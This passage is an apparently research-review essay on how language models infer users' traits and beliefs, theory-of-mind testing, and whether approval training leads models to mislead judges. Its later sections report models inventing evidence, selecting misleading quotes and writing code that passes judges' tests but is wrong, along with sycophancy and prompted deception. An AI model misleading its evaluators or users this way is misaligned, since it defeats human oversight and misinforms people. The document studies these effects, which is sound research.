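Chatbot users rarely describe themselves outright, so Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations. They took 8,011 chats from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people who also reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. After each chat they added a question whose answer should not depend on who was asking, such as whether a symptom needed medical attention or what starting salary suited a job. Llama 3 70B gave significantly different answers to Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions, and was more likely to advise Black users to seek care. Llama and Qwen3 32B both gave older users more conservative answers to politically charged factual questions.

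With thousands of conversations per question, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The average effects that Kearney and colleagues plot are around 0.05 in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 51%. They also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence changes the answer most. The groups may also differ in what they chose to talk about, as well as in how they write, so a model could respond to the earlier topic without inferring anything about the person.

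Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, kept the request more constant. They took prompts that real users had written in Chinese and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of proficiency, scored from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models. Raising one of these scores by a point improved answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but their answers to prompts with weak organisation or a limited vocabulary had similar weaknesses.

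Less fluent writers therefore get worse answers, but this may be because their requests are less clear. Content and mechanics had the largest effects, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these determine how clearly a request conveys its meaning. When they compared closely matched prompts, better grammar went with slightly worse answers, which is hard to reconcile with a bias against people who sound foreign. A model that faithfully answered a garbled request could also lose marks for misreading its user, because the automated judge saw a clean translation of the request.

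### Finding the user inside the network

Worse answers for a group don't establish that a model has identified the group. *Language Models Model Us*, an essay from a 2024 research programme, tested directly whether a model can infer who is writing. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles and asked it about the writer. It was right about gender 86% of the time (against 50% for a baseline using only population shares), ethnicity 82% (against 60%) and college education 79% (against 56%). On sexuality it did worse than the baseline. The essay argues that predicting the next word well requires information about the writer, so training on that task encourages a model to learn these inferences before anyone trains it on approval.

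Those researchers explicitly asked for the inference, which a chatbot might not make unprompted. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education level or social class. For one set of probes, they ended each conversation with "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and trained the probes to identify the trait from the activations at that point. These probes were correct for 94–98% of new synthetic conversations.

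That unfinished sentence prompts the model to work out the answer. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, because earlier work had found that the best vector for reading a trait is not always the best one for changing behaviour. The model had not been asked to guess at that point, but these probes still scored 91–96%, so the information was present while the model was preparing an ordinary reply.

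They then tested whether it affected the reply. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered the model towards opposite values of the trait. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the kinds of user on 93–100% of questions when the second set of probes was used for steering, and on 80–93% with the first set. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model offered both direct and connecting flights. After steering towards low social class, it said there were no direct flights.

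The success rates measure whether an answer suits a type of user, and don't distinguish tactful adaptation from error. The Hawaii reply is more troubling because a user's income doesn't change the flight schedule. But the vector may have encoded a general association with cheap travel as well as a belief about this user.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their probes to distinguish the user from other people in the conversation. In their training prompts, users stated their own gender, race and class while mentioning someone different, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They then tested the probes on prompts that stated none of these traits. In the French model Magistral, a first name was enough for the gender probe to agree almost perfectly with US census records. In Qwen3 14B, the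 more women an occupation employs in the United States, the more strongly the probe classified a user who mentioned it as female, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlations between class and hourly wages were weaker, from 0.40 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

These associations probably come from ordinary text. OLMo, another of the models, has public training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could count how often that data linked women to each occupation or sport. The counts had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the model's internal gender readings. An approval process may later use these associations, but it doesn't have to create them.

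The study also found that GPT-5 responded differently to stated gender and to indirect cues about it. It declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. Yet when its stored notes on the user mentioned sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation in 82.7% of choices, compared with 62.5% for sports associated with women. The refusal seems to depend on explicit mention of gender. However, the 20-point difference doesn't have to depend on an internal representation of gender. A liking for a sport may be weak but legitimate evidence about the work somebody would enjoy, and the researchers could not read GPT-5's activations to check whether it represented the user's gender.

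### Beliefs that predict later answers

A probe trained on users' true traits can miss what the model assumes about them when the model guesses wrong. If a chatbot takes a woman for a man, it will answer as if she were one. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, addresses this by measuring "revealed beliefs". The researchers ask the model a follow-up question that requires an assumption about the user, and record the assumption in its reply. A model asked where to renew a driving licence may name an office in Tokyo, which shows that it assumes the user lives in Japan.

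Choi and colleagues then trained decoders, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The training examples covered 74 kinds of user attribute, from exercise habits to technical skill, and included only cases in which Llama 3.1 acted on the attribute. The researchers held back gender, age and a few others for testing. On conversations from PRISM, the collection that Kearney and colleagues used, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers simply asked Llama. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender.

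It therefore seems to recover the assumption that the model acts on, including some of its mistakes. The figures also show that invented users are much easier to read than real ones, since Chen and colleagues' probes scored above 90% on synthetic conversations. This is another reason to doubt that the group differences in Kearney and colleagues' data all come from inferences about identity. The test on real conversations covered only gender in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, because the researchers could not find follow-up questions without strong default answers for other attributes or for the larger model. For example, when asked for a story about the user, Llama nearly always made the main character female.

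A decoder that read one middle layer could often identify a belief, but reliable steering required one that used all the layers. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues traced the model's computation to find the components that carried a belief, then edited them. The decoder predicted how the edits would change the answers, even though it had not been trained on such edits. Together with the steering results, this is good evidence for an implicit evaluator model, at least when the user is also the judge, but it doesn't show why the model uses the information.

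### A mistaken guess about a native language

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that translates activations into readable descriptions. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker writing in a second language.

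The model's switch to Russian did not depend on the word "vodka" in the prompt. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. In every case, the descriptions repeatedly named the eventual language well before the model wrote a word of it, and almost never named other foreign languages.

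Nothing in an English prompt justified so much confidence, so the researchers suspected that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, had included faulty examples. They thought someone might have translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found training data that fit this description.

Such data could teach a model to guess native languages. Suppose one English prompt in a thousand is a translation from Russian with a Russian reply. A trace of the original, such as an odd turn of phrase, survives in half of these translations but appears in only one in a thousand of the other prompts. About a third of the prompts with the trace will then have Russian replies, since 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.001) is roughly 0.33. A model that imitates the data accurately should answer about a third of such prompts in Russian, and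 almost none of the others. It has learned to infer the writer's native language from such traces, so it will also sometimes answer in Russian when a native English speaker happens to use the same phrase.

This user model had no aim behind it. Training connected it to the model's replies only because the connection fitted the examples. Imitation training has no rater to please, and a person who writes in English would presumably rather not receive an answer in Arabic. The behaviour might still look strategic from outside, because the model infers things about the user from faint cues, maintains an internal representation of the user and bases its reply on it.

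The translation tool often invents details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes that recur across many positions in the text. "Russian" might also stand for the language of the planned reply rather than a belief about the user. The evidence that the belief caused the switch would be stronger if steering the model away from the supposed native language made it reply in English again. The overall explanation is still persuasive because the researchers predicted an unusual defect in the data and then found it.

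### Guessing that the user wants reassurance

Age and nationality are only indirectly related to what a user wants to hear. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) directly studied models' guesses about what users want. They gave models messages about personal conflicts, including posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, and asked for the three most likely "mental models" of the writer. The most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation", which appeared in 12–16% of responses on average. For a general collection of chatbot prompts, the common phrases concerned creative writing.

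A model's description of its assumptions may not match what produces its answers. To connect the two, Cheng and colleagues had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, for example that the user is right, wants information or wants emotional support. They trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, then used the probes for steering. Strengthening the assumptions about validation, emotional support and companionship made Llama more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made it less validating.

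Steering the model towards assuming that the user wants objectivity made its answers more evasive, the opposite of the predicted effect. The model may have treated objectivity as a reason not to take sides. Steering had little effect on sycophancy about facts, consistent with the earlier finding that different kinds of sycophancy can have separate internal directions.

The researchers are cautious about calling these directions beliefs. A direction may capture emotional language in the message, which often accompanies a wish for support, and some other variable may cause the change in the answer. GPT-4o or Gemini also supplied the scores for many of the Llama probes, so those probes find features in Llama that predict another model's description of the user. Llama's own representation of the user may differ from that description.

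Cheng and colleagues propose that models learn from conversations between people to expect that users want reassurance. They showed crowdworkers messages written to seek validation indirectly. Workers chose reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time when they considered what the writer wanted from another person, but 58% of the time when they imagined asking an AI system the same question and said what they would expect. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% for people and 54% for AI. A model that responded to users as people respond to each other would therefore offer comfort too often.

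The first group reported what somebody was *seeking*, but the second reported what they would *expect* to get. A person may expect little sympathy from a machine and still give a sympathetic answer a thumbs-up. The survey supports the idea that ordinary text could teach a model to assume a need for comfort, but it doesn't rule out that approval contributes too.

### Helpful adaptation and the pursuit of approval

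Changing an answer to suit the user is often good service. A chatbot should explain the causes of the First World War differently to a child and to a historian. It should quote the exchange rate in euros to somebody who lives in Paris, because the user's location changes which answer is correct. Rater-tailoring becomes a problem when the answer changes even though the facts and what the user needs to know about them stay the same.

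*Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of how self-descriptions affect factual answers, says that wording and complexity may vary with the user, but the facts should stay the same. By this standard, a child who thinks the *Titanic* sank in 1913 should be corrected just as a historian would be, but in simpler terms. Leaving out the flights to Hawaii also fails this standard. The standard is less helpful for career advice or personal conflicts, where there may be no agreed fact to hold constant.

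Choi and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a fully informed user would endorse the adaptation. Few people would accept a refusal to answer a biology question if they knew the reason was their village upbringing. But someone who wants reassurance might knowingly endorse an answer that leaves out an uncomfortable truth, so a sycophantic answer can pass this test and fail the other. Neither test identifies the cause of a harmful adaptation, which may be a preference among raters but also a stereotype in the training text, a misplaced safety habit or a badly translated example.

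None of these studies shows that a model uses a person's traits to win approval. Steering can show that a model's representation of the user affects its answer, but the result would be the same if the model had learned that connection by imitation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' explanation for why less educated users get worse answers also has a gap, because the contractor who rates an answer may not have the same level of education as the user in the prompt.

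A direct test would train identical copies of one model on feedback from different people. If answers to apparently uneducated users got worse only in the copies rated by uneducated users, and improved again when those raters could check the facts first, the raters' approval would be the likely cause. Without such a comparison, a difference in accuracy between the answers given to Alexei and those given to the neuroscientist could have come from almost any stage of training.

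## False-belief tests and tracking what a reader knows

A model can identify a user as a novice or a Russian speaker without representing what that user believes about the question. To mislead a particular rater on purpose, however, the model must represent what the rater wrongly believes and keep it separate from the truth. Psychologists have tested children for this ability since 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task. They call the broader ability to work out what other people know, want and believe "theory of mind".

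Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023) includes a typical false-belief test. A bag contains popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside. The model must complete two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, so the right word for its contents is "popcorn". In the other, Sam phones a friend about finding a bag full of something, and the right word is "chocolate", because Sam has read only the label. GPT-4 completed both correctly in essentially all of 1,000 attempts. In another version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark moves the cat to a box. A model passes if it predicts that John will look in the basket.

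Like Sam, the user who remembers the *Titanic* sinking in 1913 has a false belief. A model that plans to leave the mistake uncorrected has to predict that "about a year" will look right to this user, even though the model has the correct year, 1912. If it could reason only from 1912, it would expect the user to notice the error. Failing false-belief tasks would therefore count against such a plan, but passing them is much weaker evidence for one, since a teacher needs the same ability to find and correct a misunderstanding.

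### The dispute over the first results

Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* started the argument in March 2023. It reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of 40 false-belief tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%. No one had trained the models for this, so Kosinski suggested that the ability was a by-product of learning language.

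Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the popcorn and cat stories in eight small ways, each of which should change the answer. GPT-3.5 kept giving the original answer.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
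| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark has told John about the move | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
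| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The argument is sound, but some of the altered stories are flawed. The story in which Mark tells John about the move still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could confuse a careful human reader too.

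Kosinski replied by making the tests harder. Each false-belief story now came with three controls in which the character is not mistaken. For example, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin explains what the bag contains. Reversed versions swapped the popcorn and the chocolate. A model had to complete 16 sentences correctly to solve one task, so it could no longer succeed by assuming that characters are always wrong. GPT-3.5's score dropped from 90% to 60% when Kosinski cleaned up the stories, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's score dropped only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

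All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap between the two models. If errors were independent, a model that completed 98% of sentences correctly would solve about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶), while one that completed 90% correctly would solve about 19%. This is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster in particular stories, but a modest difference in reliability could explain much of the gap. Kosinski also objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the errors in the stories about a trusted friend or a character who can't read.

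*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), by Natalie Shapira and others, takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' movements, tailoring its answers to them out of habit. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore, Cooper and colleagues cite this study and Ullman's as evidence that slight changes to the stories greatly reduced accuracy and that models may rely on superficial patterns. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang, Pang and colleagues urged Kosinski to rule out further explanations such as associative learning, as researchers on animal behaviour do.

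Most of these critics assumed that people would pass the altered tests. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On the ordinary false-belief task, both people and models scored close to 100%. The GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but 757 human participants also failed half of them. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, because people, who do have it, also stick to a familiar script.

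Another of their tests shows how a high score can be misleading. In one story, Lisa calls a friend's curtains horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew that they were new. The right answer is no. Llama 2 70B outscored people on such questions, but follow-up tests suggested that this was because it tended to say that characters didn't know things. GPT-4 did worse than people because it usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked which answer was *more likely*, GPT-4 got every question right, so it had been making the inference without committing to it.

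### Models from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary false-belief tasks are now too easy to separate good models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All of them solved the basic task, and only Grok made a mistake on the second-order version, which concerns what one character believes that another believes. A model would need similar nesting to reason about what a grader expects it to do. The paper also included new stories based on each of Ullman's alterations, in case the models had been trained on the originals. The models passed most of these.

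The models still got nearly every answer wrong when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of inside. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, where Adu will see it on returning. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the model can't picture the scene. But Claude named the test and then gave its usual answer, so it seems at least as likely that it was following a script. The study had only a couple of questions per alteration, too few to show which explanation is right.

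Claude did worse on the altered stories when the researchers switched off its reasoning. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding.

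An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested language models for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know where an object is to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there. GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to the character looking where they had last seen the object, and 0% to the object's true location. GPT-4o assigned the correct place only 43% on average when it wasn't told where the object had gone, and about 77% when it was. A leading model of 2025 could therefore keep what happened separate from what a character believed, at least in short stories. Developers have since released stronger models, which may not make GPT-5's remaining errors.

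### How a network keeps two versions of events

A model could answer a false-belief question correctly by following a familiar story pattern, so researchers have looked for representations of characters' beliefs inside the network. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. A claim about what the pitcher contained followed each story. The researchers trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral 7B to predict whether the claim was true and whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the claim was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than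 80% of the time.

Mistral often failed to use this information. It answered 95% of questions correctly when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character hadn't, worse than guessing between the two options. Zhu and colleagues then steered it in the direction for false claims that the character believes. Accuracy on false beliefs doubled to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. Steering in random directions made almost no difference.

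Steering with the vector made Mistral better at telling false beliefs from true ones, since the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek 7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right barely moved, from 37% to 38%. There, the steering seems mostly to have made the model readier to say that characters are mistaken, which raises accuracy on false beliefs and lowers it on true ones without making the model any better at telling the two apart.

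*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model, mainly Llama 3 70B, answers questions about what characters believe. For example, the model might read that Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. It is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

1. Between layers 20 and 34, the model labels things by order of appearance. The positions of "Carla" and "cup" hold labels that amount to "second character" and "second object".
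2. Between layers 33 and 38, the position of "coffee" holds copies of those two labels, along with one for the coffee itself, "second drink". It now works like an index card that links the person, the container and the drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup again, so copies of their labels reach the last position in the prompt by layer 34. The model matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink".
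4. The last position holds this label, and not yet the word, until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the label to find "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model stores one copy of a label beside some information and puts another where that information will be needed. It later finds the information by matching the two copies.

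Their best evidence comes from copying activations between stories. A second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the second story's activations at the last position into the original after layer 56, the model answered the original question with "tea". When they did this between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so this is what we would expect if those layers hold only the label "first drink".

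If the story adds that Bob can watch Carla, the model uses another lookback. It creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and between layers 24 and 31 later positions use that label to retrieve something about Carla. The model's answer about what Bob believes is in the cup then changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Because the story has only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what the model retrieves.

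This is good evidence that the model keeps track of who has seen what, and doesn't just complete a familiar phrase. But the main experiments used simple stories that the model had answered correctly, in which a character who saw nothing was ignorant rather than mistaken. The researchers also report the same mechanism in BigToM, a collection that includes false beliefs and is where Zhu and colleagues got Noor's story.

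### Inferring a belief and applying it

A model can infer someone's mental state and still fail to use it when predicting what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this failure with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

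| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The results in the last column may partly reflect the wording, because buying mouldy food is in one sense unreasonable even if Mary didn't know about the mould. The results in the middle column are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 almost always recognised that the person was unaware of the problem, but predicted what an unaware person would do only 64% of the time.

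Reminding the model of its own answer to the first question removed much of the gap. With that answer in the prompt, Claude's score on behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and on judgement from 24.9% to 84.1%. Telling it to think step by step raised the scores only to 77.2% and 39.4%. Such reasoning helps only if it brings up what the other person doesn't know. In one of GPT-4o's chains of thought, about a neighbour who sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside, the model reasoned as though the neighbour might know about the snake.

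To manipulate a rater strategically, a model has to use what the user believes to predict how the user will react, and these models often fail to do this. A model that makes such predictions unreliably would plan poorly, at least when nothing in its reasoning draws attention to the user's belief. This weakness offers little protection against habits or implicit evaluator models, because neither has to predict a reaction.

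Moore and colleagues tested how well models plan around another party's beliefs in conversation. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The persuader could not lie and could win only by revealing some facts and withholding others. The target was a scripted program that would describe its knowledge and preferences if asked. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when the prompt listed what the target knew and wanted. When it had to find this out itself, its success rate was not significantly above a 10% baseline. People won 22% of games with the list and 29% without it. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while the models did so in at most 23%.

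The easier condition resembles the *Titanic* prompt, where the user has already stated the belief, while the harder one resembles an ordinary request from a user who has revealed no beliefs. A model of o1-preview's generation could evidently exploit a belief it was given, but was bad at finding out what a user believed.

By 2026 models had become better at using actions to give others particular beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues placed models in a simulated building where they could move objects and direct characters between rooms. For example, to give a character named Olivia a false belief about where a coffee machine was, a model could let her see it in the kitchen, send her out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results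 varied more from setting to setting.

All the models were worse at producing false beliefs in a character than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high. People showed the same pattern, and the task itself explains it, since only producing a false belief requires hiding something from the character. The result is therefore no evidence that models are reluctant to deceive, though Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign for alignment.

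The same caution applies to experiments that prompt models to deceive. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, found that models such as GPT-4 could understand and induce false beliefs, while earlier models could not. Chain-of-thought reasoning improved their performance in complex scenarios. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that Hagendorff's prompts described what the other agent knew and set a goal that required deceiving it. The experiments therefore show that a model can deceive when a prompt supplies both the victim's beliefs and the motive, but not that it would adopt the motive itself or that approval training would supply one.

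### Linking belief tracking to tailored answers

To show that a model tailored an answer by tracking the user's beliefs, researchers would first have to find a representation of what the user believes, distinct from the words the user typed or the kind of person the user seems to be. They could use controls like Kosinski's. Suppose one user writes, "I remember that the *Titanic* sank in 1913," and another writes, "I remembered it as 1913 until a museum guide corrected me." Both prompts contain the wrong year, but only the first user still believes it. A probe for the user's belief should distinguish the two prompts.

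Researchers would then have to show that the representation affects the answer. Suppose they copied it from the first prompt into the second, and the model went back to "about a year" while its internal record of the true date stayed the same. That would indicate that the represented belief had changed the answer. The evidence would be stronger if a direction found in stories about characters like Noor had the same effect on answers to users. To connect the result with approval, researchers would also have to compare the model before and after training and find that training had created or strengthened this effect.

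None of these studies shows a model tailoring its answers to an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. Zhu and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues changed a model's answers about story characters, who were not judging those answers. Choi and colleagues came closer, since their decoders detected assumptions about actual users that affected the model's replies, but these assumptions concerned traits such as gender, not mistaken beliefs about the question. Even a complete demonstration would show only that the model implicitly represents its evaluator, not that it predicts the user's reaction, which strategic manipulation requires.

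## Training on the approval of hurried human judges

A model can mislead its evaluators, even without information about any individual evaluator, if they all share a weakness, such as too little time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or approval training). They trained small models of 7 billion parameters on two tasks, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

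For the first task, a model based on Llama 2 answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and a more general one trained on votes in Chatbot Arena.

The second task was to write programs for problems from a benchmark called APPS, which has about 34 tests per problem. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote 2.4 tests on average, all simple. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, not far below the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

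The time limits applied only to the people who judged the outputs, and their verdicts were not used in training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
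|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same problems. Judges of the model trained on task-specific rewards did worse than chance on the two-option questions, where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

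The question-answering model invented evidence in both its earlier and trained versions, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. When asked about open-access journals, the trained version produced quotations full of economic figures, and a judge cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained version also selected fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it argued for one option throughout, while the earlier version sometimes began defending the other.

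The trained model's programs often passed every test a judge wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests but all of the judge's, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the judge wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges found them hard to read and relied on testing. These programs also had fewer of the obvious crashes that judges looked for first.

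### Objections to the experiment

The judges don't seem to have been simply careless or easily fooled. The researchers had screened out candidates who agreed blindly with the model, and the remaining judges spent at least as long on the model's outputs after its training as before. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. The evidence is weaker for the programs, which had only ten judges and a barely significant increase in errors (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the judges' skill or time, so experts with more time might not be fooled. Helping judges more may not be a simple remedy, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to assist people who are checking an AI system that is usually right.

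Judges might also accept more wrong outputs because any further training removes clumsy mistakes and leaves subtle ones. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed reward contributed to the increase for programs. The evidence is weaker for questions, because the control rewarded only the chosen answer, not the argument for it. The arguments stayed unpersuasive, as we would expect if their persuasiveness didn't affect the reward.

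The most serious objection is to the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. At their request, GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models received none of the passage. A policy trained this way can still learn to sound convincing even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

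Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after fixing these problems. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain, while the newer model or the new prompts seem to have prevented the decline.

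They did not rerun the human study, so the remaining mistakes may still have become more persuasive. Even so, judges would accept fewer of them. If judges accept 70% of wrong answers, they accept a wrong answer on 35% of questions when the model is wrong half the time, and on about 20% when it is wrong 28% of the time.

The original team replied that they limited the information on purpose because real judges can't read a long source for every answer, and that cutting prompts is common in popular training software. However, their own judges had the passage for three minutes, while the reward model didn't get it at all. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the original paper doesn't disclose these limits. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs too, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

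The question-answering result is therefore best read as evidence of what approval training can do when a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't check. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The programming result is less compromised because the cuts affected only about a third of the prompts, but nobody has repeated it with full prompts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further support. It found that approval training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

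### What the models learned about their judges

None of the training prompts described a judge, and the reward followed the same rule throughout. The models had no reason to develop an internal variable for who was judging, because it would always have had the same value. On this reading, training blindly selected outputs that exploited a weakness common to all the judges, much as two assured paragraphs on the naval arms race could please any user who asks about the *Titanic*. (Targeting particular users takes more, because the answer must then differ between them.)

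The tangled code is strong evidence for blind selection. The programming reward came from running two tests, which don't measure readability, so training could not have rewarded the model for confusing a reader. The tangles must be a by-product of something else, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that the 384-token limit on each program encouraged dense code.

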